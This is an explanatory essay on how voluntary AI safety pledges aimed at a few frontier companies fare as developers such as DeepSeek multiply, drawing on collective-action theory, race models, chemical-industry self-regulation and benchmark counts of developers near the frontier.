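# DeepSeek, new AI developers and the safety norms written for a few companies

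## Why were AI safety norms addressed to a few companies?

AI safety norms are shared expectations about how AI developers should test, secure and release their models, whether or not a law backs them. Since 2023, governments have built the best-known of these norms by asking a short list of companies to sign pledges. This method suited an industry in which a few firms, most of them American, made the most capable models and usually kept them on their own servers. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded less than two years earlier, published R1, a model that came close to the best American systems and that anyone could download. DeepSeek had not signed the main international pledge, which other companies had signed eight months earlier.

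Most norms apply to people whether or not they have signed anything. For example, everyone who practises medicine is expected to keep patients' secrets, including people who will qualify next year. A company-targeted norm is narrower, because a government addresses it to named firms and the promise binds only those that accept it.

Governments approached firms that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 but is far behind it now, so a list of frontier developers becomes outdated as new models are released.

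The promises a company can make about a model also depend on who holds its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model can block a user, fix a fault or withdraw the product. If it instead releases the model with open weights, anyone can download, run and modify it, and the company loses most of that control over the copies.

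In 2023 only a handful of companies seemed able to build frontier AI models. Training a leading model took thousands of specialised chips running together for months. Nvidia designed most of those chips, and from October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the best ones to China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which few start-ups could raise without backing from a cloud company. Few engineers had experience completing a training run of that size, and most of them worked for the same few companies.

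The norms also focused on a few companies because new risks were expected to appear first in their models. If some future model can help a novice make a pathogen, the first model able to do so will probably be a frontier model. Watching frontier developers is therefore a way to detect each new danger when it first appears, while leaving the thousands of firms with weaker systems alone. Pledges could also be adopted quickly because no legislature had to pass them.

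### The pledges of 2023

In May 2023 the White House called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, four American companies it described as "at the forefront of AI innovation". On 21 July it announced voluntary commitments from those four plus Amazon, Inflection and Meta. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the White House fact sheet, lists eight promises. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They would guard unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, and make it easy for third parties to report flaws. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated content and report publicly what their systems could and could not do. The last two promises, to research societal risks and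 to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, were vaguer. The administration consulted 20 other governments on the text, but not China's.

In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien found the announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promises about particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the examples of that frontier. Within days CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank on national security, pointed out that the commitments therefore did not cover new models only as capable as GPT-4.

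That gap follows from the argument about risk. Suppose one signatory trains a model well beyond GPT-4. It must put the model through adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model do harm. A year later, a second signatory matches that model. The second model can do the same damage, but it is no more powerful than the industry frontier, so on a literal reading the second company doesn't have to test it. The rule as drafted covers only the first company to reach a new level of capability.

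In September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the pledges as a "bridge to government action", and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues came into force. The model-specific promises in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) now covered any generative model more powerful than the signing company's own previous best. The July wording would have required almost nothing of most of these firms, which were not building models to overtake GPT-4. The new wording also applied to companies behind the leaders, but only if they signed.

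The United Kingdom extended this approach internationally in November 2023 with the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. All 28 governments present signed a non-binding declaration on cooperation over AI risks. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, four major developers also agreed to let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the institute the access they had promised, so involving only a few companies was evidently not enough to secure compliance.

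### What 16 companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at the next summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. The 16 original signatories were:

- from the United States, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- from South Korea, Naver and Samsung Electronics
- from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
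- from Canada, Cohere
- from France, Mistral AI
- from China, Zhipu.ai

The 16 companies that made commitments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit included all seven from the July 2023 list. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, described the 16 as the most significant AI companies in the world. That was generous, since only one start-up represented a Chinese industry that already included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and DeepSeek. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has since gained more names, some of them Chinese.

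AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which groups eight commitments under three outcomes. The first outcome, which contains most of the substance, is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. A company first sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless reduced, explains how it chose them and gives concrete examples. It then assesses its models throughout their life, including before deployment, and monitors how close each one comes to a threshold. It also states in advance which mitigations it will use, such as changing the model's behaviour or tightening the security around unreleased weights.

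A company might set its threshold at a model that gives a novice serious help towards a biological weapon. If its testers find that a new model has reached that point, the company adds safeguards and tests again, and it may continue only if it assesses that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard achieves that, the company has committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", which is the strongest promise in any of the pledges. However, the company judges for itself whether the risk is low enough, because the signatories agreed to take input on thresholds from their home governments only "as appropriate" and gave no outside body the power to overrule them.

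The second outcome is accountability inside the company, with named roles, enough resources and a governance process kept under review. The third is transparency to outsiders. Companies agreed to publish how they carry out the commitments and to explain what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play in judging the risks. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but they should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

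To show that they were keeping these commitments, the signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for, which thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches them. OpenAI, a leading developer, had adopted one in 2023, called the Preparedness Framework, so the other signatories in Seoul were largely agreeing to do what OpenAI already did.

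The Seoul text changed the scope again, defining frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The word "match" closes the gap that CNAS had found. But a model six months behind the leaders still falls outside the definition, even if it can do everything that worried people about the leaders' models six months earlier.

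Some of the people quoted in the British government's press release saw the pledge as a first step. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner then leading an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said that regulation would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, hoped the pledge would serve as a basis for domestic law.

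### The same design in 2026

The method stayed in use after the governments that started it had left office. In May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate their new models before release. A broader pledge followed on 29 September, when President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. All six companies had signed at least one of the earlier pledges, and all are based in the United States.

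*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, misalignment and unintended intrusions into other people's computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found. The external check goes further than the Seoul commitments, under which companies were to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". But none of the four layers includes a threshold or a promise to hold back a model that cannot be made safe.

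The Accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read it as industry self-regulation made official. The industry had supplied the text. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, he circulated a draft before the White House lunch at which the executives agreed to it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies, which had signed the earlier commitments in July 2023 and in Seoul, did not sign the Accord.

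The signatories were given deadlines on 3 December 2026, after they met the administration's AI task force. The White House now listed SpaceX where the September reports had listed xAI. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim to" have its board committee meet by that day to review compliance, according to the wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

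### The small-club premise

From the White House meeting of May 2023 to the Accord, the conveners assumed that they could govern frontier AI through companies that are few, identifiable, in control of their models and willing to sign. This small-club premise contains four claims, any of which could be false while the others hold.

1. The developers are few. A government can negotiate with four companies, or 16, and notice when one of them misses a deadline. It cannot do that with hundreds, and each signatory would also have more rivals outside the pledge to worry about.

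2. Conveners can identify them in advance. Invitations go out before the dangerous model exists, so someone has to know who will build it. A company that reaches the frontier between two summits has promised nothing. Some laws try to avoid guessing names by setting a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which duties apply to any developer.

3. The developers keep control of their models after release. The security promises of 2023 and 2024 protect *unreleased* weights, and a company can monitor or withdraw a model only while it runs the model itself. Some signatories never fitted this description. In the Seoul press release Nick Clegg of Meta promoted Llama 3, whose weights Meta had just published, and the head of the Technology Innovation Institute said that it was committed to open-sourcing its language models.

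4. Conveners can get them to sign. The White House has contracts, regulation and publicity to offer or threaten at home, and in September 2026 Microsoft and Amazon still declined. It has much less to offer or threaten in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters.

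## Why does the number of developers matter to whether a norm holds?

Governments approached a few companies partly for convenience. There is also an economic theory of why a small group can keep a promise that a large one would break. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued, contrary to common belief, that large groups almost never act together to further a shared interest unless somebody forces or pays the members to contribute. He thought small groups might do so without being forced or paid.

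His argument concerns collective goods, which are benefits that no member of a group can withhold from the others once they exist. Public trust is a collective good for AI developers. If no model causes a disaster, every company avoids the backlash, including companies that spent nothing on safety. Each company would therefore prefer that its rivals do the spending.

A member of a group will pay for a collective good alone if its own share of the benefit is greater than the full cost. For example, a test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon might cost $20 million to develop and save the industry $100 million in accidents. If the industry has four equal companies, each would gain $25 million, so any of them would pay for the test alone. Each of 20 equal companies would gain only $5 million, so none would pay, even though the industry would be $80 million better off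 with the test.

The number of companies matters less if they are unequal. If one of the 20 receives 30% of the benefit, it will develop the test itself and the other 19 will use it for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. An industry with one large company and many small ones can therefore provide some safety for itself, though usually too little, because the large company stops paying when another dollar no longer benefits the company itself.

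When no member would contribute alone, cooperation depends on whether members notice one another's behaviour. In a group of moderate size, a company that stops contributing may provoke others to stop too, and fear of that may keep it contributing. Olson thought such a group might or might not cooperate. In a very large group, nobody reacts when one member stops contributing, so he expected cooperation only with "selective incentives", rewards or penalties aimed at individual members. The 16 companies that signed in Seoul in 2024 were few enough for outsiders to notice a missing safety framework. Olson accepted that publishing who has contributed can make it easier to notice who hasn't, so a public register might let a somewhat larger group cooperate.

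### How many companies have to join?

An agreement can work without including every company. Suppose each company that restrains itself loses c but gives a benefit b to every company, itself included. If b is smaller than c, no company will restrain itself alone. But if k companies restrain themselves together, each receives k × b and loses c, so they gain only if k × b is greater than c.

If b is $1 million and c is $4.5 million, four companies acting together would each lose $0.5 million, and five would each gain $0.5 million. The smallest coalition that benefits its members is therefore five companies, whether the industry has six or 600.

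The members of a coalition of exactly five also have a reason to stay. If one company left, the other four would lose money and give up, so the company that left would lose its $0.5 million gain. In a coalition of six, each member gains $1.5 million, but a company that left while the other five carried on would gain $5 million. Unless something penalises leaving, the coalition tends to shrink towards its minimum size, and the companies outside do better than those inside.

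New developers can change this calculation by raising c or lowering b. The cost of restraint includes customers lost to unrestrained companies, so c rises as more outsiders offer a similar product. If c rises to $8 million, the minimum coalition grows from five to nine. The benefit falls if an outsider does what members have agreed not to do. If b falls to $0.5 million while c stays at $4.5 million, the coalition needs ten members.

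Whether outsiders do this kind of damage depends on what the members are trying to achieve. Olson argued that a lobby seeking a tax cut welcomes new members and can tolerate non-members, because one firm's tax cut doesn't reduce another's. But a cartel that restricts output to raise prices needs nearly every firm in the market, because a single outsider can expand and take its customers. Because nearly every firm is needed, each can hold out for a larger share of the gains, which makes agreement harder.

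AI safety norms include promises of both types. Companies that share accident reports lose little if a rival reads them and contributes none. Companies that refuse to sell a dangerous capability are closer to a cartel, since a rival can sell it instead. Olson added that a holdout does less damage if its costs rise steeply as it expands. A developer short of chips might be in that position while it runs the model itself, but not once it publishes the weights, because others can then run the model on their own chips.

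### What if every developer means well?

Olson assumed that members pursue their own interests. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that remains even if every member wants only the common good. It arises when any one of several people can take an action, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm. The most optimistic person then determines the outcome, and in a larger group that person's judgment is likely to be further from the truth.

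In the paper's model, an action has a true value, which is negative if the action would do harm. Each person estimates this value with a random error. If each person has a chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one example, the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, so each person has about a 16% chance of making the mistake. With only four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%.

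The same formula applies to developers deciding whether to release a model. If each has an independent 5% chance of releasing something harmful, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five developers and 64% with 20. To bring the risk back to 23% with four times as many developers, each would have to cut its own chance to about a quarter of what it was, from 5% to about 1.3%.

These figures assume that developers make their decisions independently. If all 20 used the same tests and always reached the same decision, the risk would be 5%, the same as for one developer. If they fell into four groups of five, with each group always deciding alike, it would be 19%. Real developers copy one another's methods and read the same research, so their decisions are probably somewhat correlated. But when a shared test is wrong, every developer that relies on it makes the same mistake at once.

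The count should also include only developers whose decision could cause the harm. If 20 companies train models but only three can build a dangerous one, and each of those three has a 5% chance of releasing it, the risk is 14%. The risk rises as others catch up, unless the world has adapted to the danger by then. Some developers are also less careful than others. One company with a 50% chance of a harmful release adds about as much risk as 13 companies with a 5% chance each, so a norm that reaches the most reckless developer may do more good than one that reaches a dozen careful ones.

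Obvious dangers are a further exception. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) proved that the risk of someone mistakenly taking a harmful action approaches certainty as the group grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the harm exceeds it. If an action is so plainly disastrous that no well-meaning person could mistake it for a good one, extra well-meaning people add no risk. The curse is strongest for borderline cases, such as a model with large benefits and uncertain dangers.

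Bostrom and colleagues proposed three remedies. People can share their evidence before deciding. They can discount their own optimism, because if nobody else has acted, the others have probably seen reasons not to. Or they can accept a group decision, such as a majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed guidelines the following year. A vote or a conference requires the participants to know one another, and discounting requires at least a rough idea of how many there are, so both become harder when unknown companies keep arriving.

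The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, because one member can block a good action that needs everyone's consent. If a pledge took effect only when all 20 developers had signed, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the pledge would have a 64% chance of failing. This is a reason to let an agreement start with a few signatories, even if the aim is to include everyone.

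Bostrom and colleagues were unsure how often people should hold back. They conceded that mavericks have often brought about progress despite opposition from their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay in reply, emphasized this concession. If releasing a model would do more good than harm, having more independent developers makes it more likely that somebody will release it. The case for restraint is therefore strongest where a mistake would be severe and irreversible, because delaying a good release usually does less harm than a catastrophe.

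### What does another competitor do to a race?

Companies also compete, and precautions take time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

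In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The researchers calculated the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by μ, however many rivals it has. The extra danger hurts the team's prospects only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. More rivals therefore reduce the expected harm to the team from lowering its safety, but not the benefit. In equilibrium, the level of safety is s = μ/(en), capped at 1, so doubling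 the number of teams halves safety when it is below the cap.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
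| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

When μ is 1, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in skill, and adding three teams makes the race more dangerous in every row. When μ is 6, skill matters much more, and adding three teams makes the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only teams that know they are weak take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four competitors than against one.

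Information about rivals is often harmful in this model, because a leader that sees a close competitor reduces its precautions. This suggests a drawback to the 2023 White House pledge, in which companies promised to report publicly what their systems could do. But the model covers only information about capability, not published safety practices, which might reassure a rival that it can be careful without falling behind.

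The race model's biggest simplification is that the race ends when one team wins. In reality, AI companies release competing models within months of each other, and a company in second place can still make money or cause an accident. The race model also leaves out regulators and any way for teams to punish one another. It explains why an extra competitor can weaken safety, but its percentages are not forecasts for real companies.

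### Can a voluntary promise survive competition?

In later models, competitors can make promises and punish those who break them. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) describes a race between two developers over many rounds. In each round, a developer can act safely, which costs more money and is slower, or unsafely. The two share the income from their intermediate products in proportion to their speed.

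Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, used this race to study pledges. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, but an unsafe developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast and the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, both developers would be better off if both worked safely, yet each is tempted not to. Above that range, developers do better by working safely, and below it they earn more as a group by taking the risk. The lower limit doesn't show how much risk society should accept, because the calculation leaves out harm to everyone else.

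Han and colleagues then let the two developers agree in advance to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and a developer that breaks it can be punished by being slowed down. A developer that refuses to sign can cut corners without penalty. They simulated a population of 100 developers that meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most successful strategy was to sign, act safely with other signatories, punish signatories that cheated, and cut corners when facing a developer that had not signed. Developers therefore gained no advantage over signatories by staying out. Where the danger was greater, developers mostly acted safely without signing. Results were similar when an outside institution punished the cheats. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed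 and cheated anyway.

This is encouraging only for voluntary norms that carry penalties. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the White House Accord of 2026 gives anyone the power to slow down a company that breaks its word. The model also has a population of 100 developers making agreements in pairs, so it does not test whether 100 developers would keep one shared promise. Han and colleagues left agreements among many developers for future work.

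Unequal influence may help here, as it did in the example of the dominant company. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports simulations in which a few developers had many more connections than the rest. Individual and collective interests conflicted much less than they did among equally connected developers, and regulation was much less necessary. The behavior of leading developers could then matter more than the number of other developers.

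### When do more adopters make a norm stronger?

Political scientists have described norms that gain strength as they spread. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a successful norm into three stages. In the first, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt it. If enough do, the norm reaches a tipping point and enters the second stage, when others follow quickly, partly because they want to look respectable. In the third, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

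Their main example is women's right to vote. American campaigners met at Seneca Falls in 1848, but it took until 1930 for 20 states to adopt it. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years, including countries with no domestic campaign. In May 1997, 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and by the end of that year 124 had joined the treaty. In both cases the tipping point came when about a third of all states had adopted the norm.

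Some adopters matter more than others. Finnemore and Sikkink called a state critical if the norm could not achieve its purpose without that state, so a country that made land mines mattered more to the ban than one that had none. Not every critical state had to agree, since the ban spread even though the United States refused to join. Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that nobody had a good theory of why tipping points occur or how to predict them.

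Their evidence is about states, whose number changes slowly and whose leaders meet regularly. Companies can appear within a year, and some care little about what foreign governments think of them. A rule of thumb based on a third of the members is also hard to apply when nobody agrees on who the members are. The 16 Seoul signatories would be more than half of an industry with 30 frontier developers, but less than a sixth of one with 100.

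Olson's account and Finnemore and Sikkink's can both be right, because they describe promises with different costs. Suppose a company that signs also gains a reputational benefit, r, which grows as more companies sign. It will sign when b + r is greater than c. Publishing a safety framework costs little, so once most well-known companies have one, the embarrassment of having none may be enough to make the rest publish theirs. Withholding a profitable model can cost billions, and few companies would pay that much to avoid embarrassment. A company that withholds a model also loses customers to its rivals, so each new competitor raises the cost further.

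The unilateralist's curse becomes the main problem when one company's action can defeat everyone else's restraint. A gene-synthesis company that screens its orders achieves little if a dangerous customer can buy from one that doesn't. Similarly, if 19 developers keep a hazardous model private, they cannot undo a release of similar weights by a twentieth. A norm that has passed its tipping point can still fail in such cases, since even 95% adoption leaves one developer in 20 not following it.

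### The chemical industry's experience

The chemical industry has tested whether pressure from other companies is enough to make a voluntary norm work. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. The main American trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989 in response to the public's poor opinion of the industry, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Its members agreed to follow codes on safety and pollution.

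The chemical industry had a strong shared interest in making Responsible Care work, since the public tended to judge chemical companies together. Jennifer Nash, who studied codes of this kind, found that trade associations imposed them only in industries that the public considered unsafe or unable to control themselves. But she pointed out that companies could enjoy many benefits of an association's work, such as its lobbying, without joining. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, called the programme far-reaching and sophisticated but identified collective action problems in it.

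Lenox named three ways such a programme can fail. Under adverse selection, the companies with the worst records are the most eager to join, because they have the most to gain from a good name. Moral hazard arises when a company joins and then neglects the work, knowing that outsiders cannot easily check. Free riding occurs when a company stays out but benefits from the reputation that members work to build.

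King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared toxic emissions from plants owned by members of the chemical industry's self-regulation program with those from other chemical plants. Members' plants improved more slowly, though they should have improved faster if companies imitate respectable peers, as Finnemore and Sikkink argued that states do. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong pressure to conform, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

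The comparison suggests that a norm won't work simply because most of the big companies have signed. The programme's members had a shared reputation to protect and an established association to organise them, and most AI developers have less in common than that. Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison doesn't prove that membership made any plant dirtier. It also doesn't measure the effect of group size, because the researchers didn't compare a small programme with a large one.

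In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's representative replied that the programme had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and now included a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Lenox acknowledged that the chemical industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, but credited public pressure and more efficient production.

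King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and often use third parties to check compliance. He added that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care to improve. The White House Accord of 2026 has third-party checks but no penalties.

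## How many companies can now build models near the frontier?

Between three and several dozen companies could build models near the frontier in 2026, depending on how nearness is measured. The measure can be how many months a company trails the best model, how many points lower its own model scores on a set of tests, or how much computation it used in training. The choice matters for norms because 30 developers probably can't watch one another the way three can.

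### What R1 changed in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, the company grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and hardly anyone had heard of it before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-4 scored about 126 on it in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139, compared with 134 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the leading American models. Eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI released o3-mini, which scored 141.

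R1 changed what people expected more than what they used. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did any economically valuable work with it. But governments now had to allow for a strong model from a company they had never dealt with, and more such companies followed. In November 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests models for the US government, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. CAISI found that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at their country's frontier.

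### Counting by test score

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs the same tests on every major model and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) shows OpenAI leading at the end of April 2026 with 60 points and at least five other companies within eight points. Three of those were Chinese: DeepSeek (with its new V4 Pro), Moonshot and the phone maker Xiaomi.

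Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six companies had models scoring above 50 by mid-July, up from two in early June. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 scored 51. It was built by Z.ai, a Chinese start-up that signed the Seoul commitments under its older name, Zhipu. Alibaba joined these companies in August. Willison (2026) noted that its small Qwen 3.8 27B matched GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, and was one point behind much larger models from Z.ai and DeepSeek.

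By December the group had shrunk. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all the top ten places on 8 December. The table lists these counts alongside one from Epoch AI's scale.

| Index and date | Distance from the best model | Developers within it |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 5 points | At least four: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta |
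| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 10 points | At least seven: the same four, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai |
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | 10 points | Six: Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Z.ai, Meta |
| Artificial Analysis in Huxiu, December 2026 | 10 points | Three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |

Google's absence in July is odd, since its best model was three points behind the leader in April. A change in Artificial Analysis's tests probably explains it. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of open-weight models, warns that differences in scores between versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

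The tests changed again on 27 October. According to Huxiu, the new version gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers, up from 45%. It also gives 55% to four complex tasks that a model must carry out as an agent. Some of the fall from six companies to three therefore comes from harder tests. But the American lead also grew on the new version alone. In little more than a month, the best American score rose from 58 to 65, while the best Chinese score rose from 46 to 47, a score shared by MiniMax M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. If "near" included models 23 points behind, the December count could also include MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai.

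No company based outside the United States and China appears in any of these counts. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, had 26 points in Raschka's snapshot of early November. Epoch AI has listed Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and Britain because the laboratory is based in London but owned by an American company.

The count also depends on the type of work. In early November, Artificial Analysis compared 15 models by professional field. In strategy and operations, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Moonshot and SpaceXAI all scored between 55 and 61. In engineering, Anthropic's best model scored 65, Moonshot's 50 and SpaceXAI's 42. A single "frontier" is therefore a simplification. Epoch AI's scale also has wide margins of error. In May, its range for Kimi K2.6 overlapped with its range for the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro.

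### Counting by computation

Companies can also be counted by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. At least five companies appear to have trained models with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba had passed that level, and Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Google had almost certainly passed it too, but Epoch AI had no figure for its recent models. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 each used more than 10^26 operations.

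The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk at that threshold of 10^25. GPT-4, from 2023, is above it at about 2 × 10^25, while R1 is below it at 4 × 10^24 despite scoring 13 points higher on Epoch AI's scale. The mismatch between computation and score can be much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a sixtieth of the computation xAI used for Grok 3, yet Kimi K2.5, released about a year later, scored 148 to Grok 3's 139.

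A count based on training compute leaves out the companies that made people doubt that only a few could build models near the frontier. It may leave out fewer of them now, because DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters and probably took more compute to train than its predecessors. But few estimates of training compute have been published for the 2026 models.

Total computing capacity may be a better indicator of who can stay near the top. Huxiu cites a forecast by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic would each control the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips by the end of 2026. That is five times the capacity of the AI team at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and more than 36 times that of DeepSeek.

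### How many months behind?

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag in months, from the earliest date on which any closed model reached the same score to the open-weight model's release. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older.

By the same rule, the gap for Kimi K3 is only 37 days. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that Claude Fable 5, released that much earlier, was the first model to reach Kimi K3's score of 57 on that index.

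This kind of gap gives the age of the model that the follower has matched, but doesn't predict how long the follower will need to match the current leader. On the day GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, it was still nine points behind Fable 5.

Other estimates are mostly longer:

- Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14.
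- Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the same Epoch AI scale to compare open-weight models with closed ones from January to May 2026.
- CAISI (2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.
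- Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, looked only at hacking skills. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes its finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind, against six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.
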